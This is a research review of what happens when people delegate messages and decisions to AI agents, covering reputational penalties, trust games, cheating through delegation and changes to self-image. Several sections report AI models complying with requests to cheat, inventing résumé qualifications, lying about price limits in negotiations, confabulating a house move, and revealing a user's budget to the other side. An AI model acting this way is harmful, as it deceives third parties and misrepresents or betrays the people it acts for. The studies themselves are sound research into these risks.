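Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study also rated the importance of disclosure in general, at an average of 5.4 out of 7. When asked how they would view a text if they saw that its author had used AI to help write it, their average answer was 4.17, where 4 means neither more negatively nor more positively. The researchers call this a disclosure paradox, in which people say that others should disclose AI use but think less of those who do.

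The prediction of neutrality was partly right, since the question was about AI help, and participants barely penalised help with a work email. The paradox is much stronger when the AI has written everything, because readers presumably most want to know about that, and the writer has the most reason to hide it.

People who don't disclose their AI use risk being found out. Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. The experiments didn't measure the damage of being found out later. But if it were twice the damage of admitting AI use at the start, staying silent would still be the better bet for anyone who thought the chance of discovery was below one half, as many people would for a single email.

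When an agent handles all of someone's correspondence, each message is another chance for a recipient to notice. If each message had a 2% chance of revealing the agent, the chance of discovery over fifty messages would be about 64%. Leaving aside whether she owes Tom the truth, Maya would therefore have more reason to tell him about an agent than about one AI-written email, especially if the agent answers within a minute.

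### When money is at stake

Participants in these studies lost nothing by rating someone harshly. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf et al., 2025), by contrast, had people play for money, and tested delegation of choices instead of messages. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five standard two-player games online. ChatGPT could choose for one player in each pair, who still received the resulting payoff. In the versions where the use of AI was disclosed, the other player made two decisions, one in case a person was choosing and one in case ChatGPT was.

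| Game | What players could do | If the person chose | If ChatGPT chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Send money that grows in value and hope the other returns some | 74% trusted | 62% trusted |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate for mutual gain or betray the other | 56% cooperated | 49% cooperated |
| Stag hunt | Try for a large joint reward or take a small safe one | 76% cooperated | 70% cooperated |
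| Coordination game | Try to pick the same item as the other | 69% picked the most common item | 60% picked it |
| Ultimatum game | Offer a split that the other can reject, leaving both with nothing | Average offer 4.81 | Average offer 4.53 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), reports an average loss in expected payoff of 6%, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. That loss is small compared with the steep falls in ratings of Alex, but the players were giving up real money.

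People's caution was mostly unnecessary. Petrova (2026) explained in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that ChatGPT tended to make cooperative and generous choices, and that the losses came mainly from people withholding trust. The exception was the coordination game, where ChatGPT rarely picked the expected item.

Effort does not explain these results very well. In some pairs, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, so the player it acted for had not shirked. Participants treated ChatGPT about as generously in those pairs as when the other player had chosen to delegate. They said they found the AI less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. They also cared less about an equal outcome when the AI was choosing, even though a person would receive the money. Distrust of the agent thus reduced its principal's earnings, much as impression transfer can reduce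 goodwill toward a principal.

Choosing to delegate may have made things worse. On the researchers' overall index of choices, the gap between decisions towards people and decisions towards ChatGPT was 0.08 when players had chosen to delegate and 0.04 when chance had decided. But the preregistered comparison of generosity towards ChatGPT showed no reliable difference.

Personalising ChatGPT did not help either. Some participants answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then made choices as a person with those answers would. Their partners knew this and reacted in the same way. However, seven answers give little information about a person, and participants on average did not think the personalised ChatGPT represented the other person adequately.

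When partners could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was choosing, they behaved as they did towards people, even though they expected others to delegate. Players delegated 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when their partners would know. The incentive to hide delegation therefore affected behaviour, but only by three percentage points. The games were also single encounters between strangers, whereas colleagues who deal with the same agent every week could learn whether it usually cooperates.

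### What managers expect their staff to think

Many people who could delegate communication to an AI expect others to think less of them if they do. In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2026) studied whether leaders would delegate talking with their employees to an AI assistant, which would contact the employees itself. They ran four preregistered studies with 2,507 American participants. Three of the studies measured only what people said they would do.

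In the first study, 206 managers said they would use an AI assistant to collect feedback from their staff 44% of the time, on average. The researchers coded the managers' descriptions of when and why they would not use it. About 53% mentioned something related to showing care, such as making employees feel that their situation mattered, and 28% mentioned keeping control.

The second study manipulated both concerns. The researchers asked 1,199 people to imagine managing a team of 20 and showed them an AI-written email to an employee who felt overwhelmed. The email was either warm or more distant and efficient, and participants read that managers either could or could not fully control the AI. Participants said they would use the AI 32% of the time after seeing the warm email, compared with 22% after the distant one. Full control raised use from 24% to 29%. Care had the larger effect, but a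 different email or a more alarming loss of control could have changed that. Even with the warm email, participants wanted to communicate directly about two-thirds of the time.

In the third study, 302 managers considered routine messages, such as schedule updates, that either a human executive assistant or an AI assistant could handle. They would use the human assistant 49% of the time and the AI 41%, which suggests that their reluctance to use the AI was not only a dislike of having anyone else speak for them. They expected the AI to convey less care to their staff (3.62 compared with 4.06 on a seven-point scale), and this accounted for part of their preference. They expected about the same control over both, perhaps because a manager gives up the exact wording either way.

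Much of the managers' reluctance seems to be about delegation in general, since they wanted to communicate directly about half the time even when the assistant was human. Raveendhran and colleagues conclude that the reluctance is specific to AI, but that is true only of the additional eight points when the assistant was an AI.

In the last study, 599 managers believed they were about to lead a real online team. For each of six topics, they chose whether to ask team members for feedback themselves or have an AI assistant call the team. They gave the AI 71% of the operational topics, such as deadlines and work assignments, but only 31% of the sensitive ones, such as bullying. This matches Claessens and colleagues' finding that people judging others' use of AI minded it much less in practical tasks.

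In the second and third studies, the managers knew that their employees would know about the assistant. The studies therefore didn't test what managers would do if they could delegate secretly, as they could with an agent that writes from their own account.

### Influencers who delegated their replies

Delegation can also strengthen a relationship, at least by one measure. *When Influencers Delegate Replies* examined the introduction of an AI agent that answered comments on behalf of influencers on a major social media platform. It compared changes in behaviour between users who received a reply from an influencer's agent and users who did not. Users received their first replies at different times, which helps to separate the effect of a reply from general trends on the platform.

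Users who received an AI reply commented more on the influencer's later posts, including sponsored ones, and reposted more. The effect was larger among loyal followers and when the reply was relevant, prompt and close to the influencer's style. It was weaker for heavily commercialised influencers and for those who covered technology. One guess is that followers of technology influencers recognise AI more quickly.

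The comparison group helps explain why these results differ so much from the experiments' results. Followers who got no AI reply would often have got no reply at all, whereas Zhu and Molnar compared readers who learned that AI had written Alex's email with readers who learned that Alex had written it. Comments also increased more for influencers who had rarely replied before, and on posts with fewer AI replies. A follower who never expected an influencer to spend time on a reply loses little when an agent writes one, but Tom expects Maya to write her own apologies.

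How much this evidence counts against a penalty also depends on whether followers knew that an agent was replying. If they thought the influencer wrote the replies, the result fits what Zhu and Molnar found for unlabelled messages. Similarly, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 participants talk online to a partner and found that AI created more closeness than humans did in emotional conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. The AI in that study was not acting for anyone, so no principal's reputation was at stake. Followers may also comment more because they enjoy getting replies, without thinking any better of the influencer.

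### Will the penalty fade?

People may get used to AI messages. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes two studies of AI assistance with text, audio and video, published by Zoe Purcell and colleagues in the *British Journal of Psychology*. Among the 477 British and 765 American adults who took part, those more familiar with AI found its use more acceptable.

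The same participants judged themselves and others differently. In the American study, they rated the likelihood that others would use such tools at 71 out of 100, but their own at 40. They also found AI use slightly more acceptable in others than in themselves. Secrecy bothered them mainly when they could compare it with openness. British participants who rated both gave open use 3.41 out of 5 for acceptability and secret use 2.72, while Americans who saw only one of the two rated them almost equally.

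Purcell and colleagues collected these data in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and more recent evidence on whether familiarity with AI makes people more tolerant of its use is mixed. In Nakano and colleagues' study, participants with higher AI literacy were more tolerant of AI-written text. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that people who used generative AI at least every other day penalised known AI use slightly less but were no more likely to suspect it. In the games, however, experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses. People who like AI also use it more, and these comparisons can't separate that from the effect of familiarity.

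If the reputational penalty comes from unease about a new technology, it should shrink as the technology becomes ordinary. But familiarity may not reduce it much if people object to the lack of effort, since regular users know best how little work an AI-written apology takes.

The gap could still narrow in a less welcome way, if readers grew more suspicious of every message. At present, people who write their own messages and people who secretly use AI get the same full credit. If readers came to think that AI wrote half of all such emails, then by Zhu and Molnar's formula, their impression of someone like Alex, with no information about authorship, would fall from 0.43 to about −0.28. Admitting to AI use would then lower that impression by roughly half as much as it does now. People who still wrote their own emails would lose credit too, unless they could prove the words were their own,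 perhaps by writing by hand or phoning.

Readers do not seem close to assuming that everyone writes with AI, particularly people they know. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had. The reputational penalty for using AI may last longest in personal letters, because readers object to it most there and are least likely to expect it.

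## Does delegation make people present themselves less honestly?

Readers who thought less of Alex for using AI objected mainly to the lack of effort. Their objection doesn't show that the email was dishonest, because the effort someone puts into an apology doesn't determine whether it is true.

Suppose Maya applies for a job that requires Spanish but speaks only basic Spanish. She could tell her agent to write that she is fluent. She could tell it to get her an interview and let it decide how to describe her Spanish, which it then exaggerates. Or she could ask it to tidy up her application and discover at the interview that it had dropped the word "basic". All three applications mislead the employer, but Maya's part in it ranges from giving the order to failing to check. Delegation could make self-presentation less honest even if people themselves became no more willing to lie.

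### A dial between accuracy and profit

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. Participants delegated reports about money rather than messages about themselves.

The main test was the die-roll task. Participants saw a die roll on a screen, reported the number, and earned that many cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls. Reporting them honestly earned 35 cents in total, while reporting a six every time earned 60 cents.

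In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the die rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some wrote rules stating what the program should report for each number. Others chose whether to train it on example reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | What cheating involved | Share who were honest |
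|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Entering a false number | 95% |
| Through rules | Stating which false number to report | About 75% |
| Through training examples | Choosing examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Turning the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

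Classing only 15% of participants as honest probably overstates how many set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been classed as honest 14% of the time. Participants presumably did not choose at random, and the results held when the researchers changed the labels. But moving the dial one notch towards profit was enough to count as partial cheating, whereas people reporting by hand had to enter a number they knew was false.

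### Profiting from a lie without ordering it

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Many people pass up a dishonest gain because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Writing a rule that turns every two into a six means spelling out the lie, which probably feels much like telling it. Someone who instead turns a dial to "maximize profit" names only an aim and leaves the program to work out the false reports, so they can say afterwards, perhaps sincerely, that they never told it to lie.

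The excuse was weak in this task because payment depended only on the reported numbers, so there was no honest way to increase it. Anyone who thought briefly about the dial would have realised this, so many participants apparently needed very little excuse. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though, because honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who had to write the lie as an explicit rule. The researchers had not expected that drop.

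People can be just as vague in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

Human agents can provide the same cover. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose someone to divide money for them tended to choose whoever would give the least away. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

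Gratch and Fast (2022) had earlier warned in *The power to harm* that AI assistants could lead to unethical behaviour, but they emphasised the danger of users dictating the values an assistant worked by. Users could do this by telling it how to do a task as well as what to do, and so bypass social and regulatory checks. One such social check, according to USC ICT's *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (2023), is that teammates normally call each other out for bad behaviour, which they do less when they deal with each other through assistants. Gratch and Fast worried about users who could specify too much, whereas people in the die-roll studies behaved worst when they specified least.

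Some evidence also supports Gratch and Fast's concern. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), Mell, Lucas and colleagues, including Gratch, asked people which tactics they would accept in a negotiation. The list named the tactics openly and, according to USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), included outright lies, withholding information, feigned anger and appeals for sympathy. Feigned anger is a false presentation of oneself, so it is closer to impression management than reporting dice rolls is.

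People with little experience of negotiating accepted deception more readily when setting guidelines for an agent than when describing what they would do themselves. Experienced negotiators accepted it either way. In the last of the three studies, participants programmed an agent to negotiate for real money, then practised against someone else's agent and could revise their instructions. Those who faced a tough opponent became much more willing to have their agent lie and manipulate emotions. Everyone in that study used an agent, so this increase shows the effect of a bad experience rather than of delegation.

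Other researchers have found that delegation improves behaviour. In experiments by de Melo and colleagues, discussed by Mell and colleagues, people programmed agents to treat others more fairly than they treated others in person. One explanation is that people think about general principles when they write instructions in advance, but react out of annoyance during a negotiation. The two sets of findings don't directly contradict each other, because a person can seek a fair split and still lie to get it.

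### Will the agent obey?

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. Participants said a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, though independent raters put the share at 40%. Participants did not reliably ask for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent.

The agents' responses differed much more, although both people and models nearly always followed instructions to be honest. When told to report a six every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Many human agents reported the true rolls instead, even though the researchers paid them to do what the principal intended.

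The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. This time participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

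Refusing cost the human agents very little, at most 50 cents in the die-roll task. A secretary who could lose their job for refusing might well obey more often. Still, asking a colleague to vouch for an invented qualification risks a refusal and an awkward conversation, and these models rarely posed either risk.

Adding a warning to the models' instructions had a limited effect. The mildest warning stated that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity", a phrase summarizing the stated values of the companies that made the models. Rahwan told Scientific American that the companies' language had failed to deter unethical requests. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A user who wants the model to lie is unlikely to add that ban, so a company would have to add it, and would need a different ban for every kind of lie.

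All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how current models would respond to the same requests. The results about people should remain valid for longer. After trying both kinds of delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves.

### Do people excuse a machine?

A principal might be bolder through an agent if people judged agents by a laxer standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested whether people apply a different standard to fairness, but did not test honesty. The study asked 1,153 British adults about the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide £10 and the other has to accept it. Half judged a person's decision, and half judged a language model's decision on a person's behalf. They rated every possible split from very inappropriate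 (−1) to very appropriate (1), and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both the person and the model. But they rated eight of the 11 splits lower when the model made them, including the equal split, which scored about 0.2 points lower. Even giving away £6 or £7 seemed less appropriate when the model did it. This looks more like unease about a machine deciding at all than a stricter rule about fairness.

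In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans considered the ultimatum game, where one player offers a split and the other can refuse it. They found it no less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer than for a person. They thought refusing a model's offer was more acceptable than refusing a person's, but the difference was reliable only for generous offers of 60% or more. Participants may have suspected a catch, or felt that people don't owe gratitude to a machine.

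People seem to hold an AI agent to the same ideal as a person and to think slightly worse of it for the same conduct. If this also applies to honesty, someone whose agent stretches the truth can't count on others to excuse it just because software did it.

### From dice to job applications

The die-roll task is very different from self-presentation, because nobody meets the participant or forms an opinion of them, and a reported roll is either true or false. The task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive selling. But 95% of people reported their own rolls honestly, and few people are that honest about themselves. Maya, for example, was ready to invent a family commitment to get out of a dinner. Delegation has less room to reduce honesty when people already embellish without it.

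Other differences make self-presentation more vulnerable to dishonesty. People rarely give an agent rules about how to describe them. They usually ask it to make them sound experienced or to find them a date, which is much closer to setting the dial. The truth is also harder to establish. Whether Maya "led" a project or "worked on" it is partly a matter of taste, and "easy-going" in a dating profile can't be checked. The direction of the die-roll results therefore probably carries over, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

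Job applications allow a more direct test, because a résumé can be compared with the facts. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten fictional résumés several times for each of two job advertisements. Each résumé came with lists of its true claims and of plausible things the candidate did not have, such as certificates or languages. The standard prompt neither encouraged nor forbade making up claims. The résumés were drafted automatically and never sent to an employer, but an agent that applied for jobs unsupervised would send much the same text.

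With the standard prompt, 58 of 60 résumés contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was 6.8 per résumé. Some were small changes, such as leaving out "basic" or "prototype", but in six résumés the model invented a name for the candidate because the original had none. Results were worse for people who had changed careers, because the model tended to turn experience in one field into credentials in a neighbouring one.

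| Version | Résumés with an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Prompt forbidding unsupported additions | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Standard prompt, then human review | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Standard prompt, newer model | 90.0% | 4.65 |

The newer model, Claude Fable 5, invented no names and was much less likely to claim a missing qualification just because the advertisement asked for it, but it still embellished nine in ten résumés. Another AI model counted the errors and agreed with a careful human check about 90% of the time. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two prompts is far too large to be explained by miscounting.

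Takano reviewed the drafts, as people do in assistance, but missed about half of the dropped qualifiers and plausible additions despite having the list of true claims. A real applicant would know their own history better but would have less reason to object to a flattering mistake. The AI judge also rated the standard résumés as a slightly better match for the job than those written under the stricter prompt (4.88 compared with 4.55 out of 5), partly because the model had invented details that the employer wanted. People who choose a résumé tool by how impressive the results look may therefore choose the less honest one.

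### Bargaining, and a house move that never happened

An agent with a goal and no instructions about honesty often misleads in negotiations. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bargained with each other over groceries. Each received a role, a short description of its situation and a price limit, but no instruction to deceive. The delegation was simulated, since the models did not represent real buyers and sellers.

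Another model scored how truthful the agents were about their own limits. A score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading but technically true claim, and 2 keeping quiet without lying. When only one side knew both limits, its agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one exchange, an Opus 4.7 seller named a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. A second AI judge found more outright lies than the first, so the line between lying and misleading is unclear here. Many human negotiators consider it fair to bluff about their limit.

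The deception didn't lead to better deals. The side that knew less usually got the better price, because it opened with tougher offers. A small model trained to maximise its profit did get better deals, but it also became less honest, by up to 0.72 points on the scale, though nothing in the training rewarded deception. A company that trained its agents on the deals they closed could also make them less honest without intending to.

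*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents in a strategy game broke 44% of their stated intentions when they had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. These figures are weak evidence of how an agent would speak for a person, because the agents did not represent anyone and changes of plan were counted as lies.

Agents can also make false statements that serve no goal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. During a long exchange about spending a day with someone's dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply, saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The same tendency may explain Muse's claim that Robb was at home.

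Another agent in the experiment wrote as a down-on-his-luck cowboy with holes in his boots, because an employee called Rowan had asked for that. Presumably no colleague believed it. The invented house move was much easier to believe. Everyone in this market knew that agents were writing the messages, but a colleague who read about the move in an ordinary email would have had no reason to doubt it and might have acted on it.

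### When the agent is the more honest one

An agent can also present people more truthfully than they would themselves. Takano's stricter prompt removed 86% of the unsupported claims while keeping more than 99% of the true ones. An applicant inclined to exaggerate could get a plainer résumé from such a tool than they would have written alone. An agent that can read old contracts might also correct a job title or date that the user had misremembered in their own favour.

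A more honest agent doesn't always serve its principal better. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints to the other side while negotiating a rental. The same model had misled its opponents about its price limits in the grocery experiments. A model therefore doesn't seem to be simply honest or dishonest, and what it reveals depends heavily on the situation and the instructions.

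*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent speaking to outsiders should protect its principal's private information and hold the principal's position under pressure, without refusing reasonable requests. An agent can do this without lying. For example, a tenant's agent can decline to name a budget, just as the tenant could. But giving a false budget would hide the real one at least as well as declining, so developers who reward agents only for keeping secrets may end up with agents that sometimes deceive.

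People also hide the truth out of embarrassment, and delegation might help with that. Someone who can't afford a friend's wedding abroad may invent a work trip, but might find it easier to let an agent explain about the money. The distance that lets people profit from a lie without telling it themselves could also help them admit something embarrassing. This would only work if they wanted the other person to know, however, and Maya had not wanted Tom to hear about her operation.

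## How does being represented by an agent change the person?

An agent that makes an embarrassing admission for someone spares them the experience of making it. That could matter because people learn about themselves partly from what they say to others and how others respond. Someone who finally tells a friend about their money troubles may come away feeling like a more open person. If an agent sends the message while they are asleep, it is less clear that they change at all.

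### Posing as an introvert

Long before AI agents, psychologists had evidence that people can come to resemble the self they present. In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, Gonzales and Hancock (2008) tested whether this also happens online, and called the change identity shift.

In their experiment, 76 students answered four questions about topics such as family holidays and time with friends, while trying to come across as either introverted or extroverted. The students picked examples from their own lives that fitted the assigned trait rather than inventing them. Some typed their answers into a private document that one graduate student would later analyse. Others posted theirs on a public blog, along with their name, age, hometown and dormitory. Afterwards everyone privately rated their real personality on a scale from 10 (very introverted) to 110 (very extroverted).

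| Where they wrote | Self-rating after acting introverted | Self-rating after acting extroverted |
|---|---|---|
| Public blog | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Private document | 80.6 | 71.4 |

Students who had acted introverted on the blog rated themselves about 13 points less extroverted than those who had acted extroverted there. Among students who used the private document, those who had acted introverted rated themselves as more extroverted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

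Gonzales and Hancock preferred to explain this by public commitment, meaning that people feel bound to be the person they have claimed to be in front of others. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they are like by observing their own behaviour. If that were the explanation, the private writers' self-ratings should also have shifted towards the quiet or sociable lives they described, but they did not.

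Posting in public made a significant difference only to the students who acted introverted, and part of that difference comes from the oddly high scores of those who acted introverted in private. The students didn't rate their personalities beforehand, so the shift is inferred from comparing groups. The blog writers also gave their names, while the private writers avoided identifying details, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an audience from the effect of being identifiable. It also doesn't show whether the change lasted beyond that session. Jorge Peña's research, reported in Dolan's *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* (2020), suggested that a virtual reality experience may not be enough to produce the shift.

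### When the agent writes the posts

Every student in the blog experiment wrote their own answers. *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory*, which draws together the later research, describes identity shift as the result of "intentional self-presentation in a mediated context". By that definition, Maya should be unaffected if her agent sends fifty warm messages overnight, because she didn't intend any of them and can't infer that she is warm from things she didn't do.

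Public commitment is different because it depends on what other people believe. The agent wrote from Maya's account, so she is identifiable whether or not she wrote the message. Tom has read that she would love to have him over, so he will treat her as someone who likes hosting. She can play along or explain that she never said it, and playing along is easier. So delegation probably weakens the identity shift that comes from watching oneself but leaves much of the shift that comes from living up to other people's expectations. This is a guess from theory, since neither source tested an agent that speaks for someone.

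Some evidence suggests that people's views of themselves can shift even when they aren't performing for an audience. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* that after people talked about personal topics with a chatbot, their ratings of their own traits moved towards the chatbot's traits. The chatbot wasn't representing them to anyone else, but someone who spends an hour a day instructing a cheerful agent is having much the same kind of conversation.

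### Friends meet the clone

In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying delegation by asking people what they would do if an AI clone handled their social media. They held 38 interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn. First, 14 people considered eight imagined uses of a clone of themselves.

| Imagined use | What the clone would do |
|---|---|
| Interactive profile | Chat with the user's contacts in the user's manner |
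| Cross-media posting | Adapt one post to suit each platform |
| Housekeeping | Like and comment on friends' posts |
| Personalised reach-out | Introduce the user to new contacts |
| Undercover rejection | Write and deliver messages turning down invitations |
| Trending topics | Write posts so that the user can join in |
| Mood modifier | Change the tone of the user's replies as they write |
| Group simulation | Hold a discussion with other people's clones |

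The mood modifier would assist the user, but in most of the other uses the clone would act for the user. Six of the 14 participants then supplied 100 of their own messages each, which the researchers used to prompt GPT-4 to imitate them. Each of the six also recruited three friends, who discussed six of the uses and chatted with the clone for five minutes, knowing it was a clone. Finally, the six participants read what their clones had said.

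Participants expected to become more like their clones for two reasons. The first was self-improvement, since an owner might copy a clone that handled people well. One participant admitted that this was "a bit of a challenge to your own personality", but thought it would count as personal growth if he copied only traits he already wanted to work on. The second reason was consistency. Someone whose contacts had got used to a lively, attentive clone would feel pressure to be the same in person. This is close to public commitment, except that the owner has to honour a commitment the clone made. Participants were much less comfortable with the second reason, and one wondered whether she would still be herself or just "trying to be like" her clone.

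Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that users "tend to behave more like their clones", but the participants they interviewed described only what they expected to do. None of them used a clone for as long as a month, and the chatbots never wrote from anyone's real account. All the participants were under 35, and six of the first 14 described themselves as experts in AI.

The interviews are more convincing about what people want, and owners and friends disagreed on this. Ten of the 14 prospective owners liked the idea of keeping up with friends or meeting people with so little effort. Six of the 18 friends said they would be displeased to interact with a clone, and one said it could affect whether she wanted to continue the relationship. The friend would still be reading and answering while the owner did neither. Liu and colleagues suggest that clones might lead people to keep more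 acquaintances, because each would take almost no effort, while doing little for close friendships or even harming them. Most owners wanted a clone that showed only their good side, but participants wanted a truer picture when they imagined being the recipient.

Owners and friends would also handle misunderstandings differently. Every owner said they would take responsibility if the clone behaved badly, and most would contact the friend themselves. Friends said they would usually let it pass because raising it would be awkward, unless the problem was serious and the friendship close. But the friend is the one who sees the problem, so an owner who is willing to apologise may never hear about it, and other people may go on treating them as someone slightly different. In one test chat, a friend asked a clone for the worst film it had ever seen, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online.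 The friend knew that the owner had never watched it. In a real conversation, a stranger would have believed the answer, and an acquaintance who doubted it would probably have kept quiet.

### Fear of one's double

Two of the researchers on the clone interviews, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon, had earlier studied how people feel about being copied, working with Patrick Lee and Ning Ma. According to The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, 20 participants considered eight imagined scenarios involving AI clones. Their fears fell into three groups, and the first two concern the person who is copied.

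The first was doppelgänger-phobia, a fear of the clone and of what others might do with it. Participants worried that a double could exploit their identity or take their place. The second was identity fragmentation, the worry that a copy would make them less unique and disturb their sense of being one coherent person. The third, living memories, was the concern that people who talk to a clone of someone they know might become too attached to it or form a false picture of the original.

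These were also reactions to stories. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), on chatbots that imitate the user for mental health support, cautions that adolescents may find it harder to separate their identity from a clone's influence because that identity is still forming.

An agent like Muse copies its user less closely, so it may frighten people less, but it could still cause milder fragmentation. Someone who looks back at a week of sent messages and can't tell which ones they wrote has a small reason to wonder what was distinctive about their own writing.

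### Picking up the AI's opinions

People also present themselves through their opinions, and here researchers have run large experiments. All of them tested assistance.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw text suggested by a version of GPT-3 whenever they paused, and the researchers had set up the model to argue for one side. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

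People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect was smaller but still present among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

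In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shifts in opinion were small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Only about a third of those who already agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed, thought it had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier opinions only after the writing, when the assistant might already have affected how people remembered them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, describes two further preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the second, the researchers measured opinions weeks in advance and used GPT-4 and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The attitudes of people who used the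 assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not. Warning participants that the assistant was biased made no difference, whether the warning came before or just after the writing, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

The first of these experiments, on standardised testing, is more relevant to delegation. The views of people who wrote with the biased assistant shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words. Reading the same arguments as a plain list before writing had a weaker effect.

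Four of the five researchers on the 2023 study also worked on the new one, which extends their result but does not independently replicate it. They measured only short-term effects and built the assistants to have strong opinions. The topics were public issues, on which many people have weakly held views. People's views of whether they are kind may be harder to change.

*Reactive Writers* helps to explain why people don't notice. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 people and asked what they had been thinking at each point. Participants began by recalling their own experiences, but when a suggestion appeared they switched to judging it. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They tended to keep whatever they did not disagree with. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but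 ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in full control because they could always change the text. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people wrote more about topics the AI had raised, even in the parts they composed themselves.

Full delegation might protect people from this. When an agent writes and sends a message alone, the principal has no suggestions to judge, and skimming the sent folder later is closer to reading the plain list. Maya's opinions might not change when her agent tells a colleague that she supports the new office layout, but she would then have to defend a view she doesn't hold or take it back. The experiments on public commitment suggest that some people in her position would come to hold that view.

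### Whose words are they?

People often prefer AI text written in their name, which is more worrying than if they disliked it and discarded it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. Convenience can't easily explain this, because they had already written their own. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, or a third of the total, they said it better reflected their opinion.

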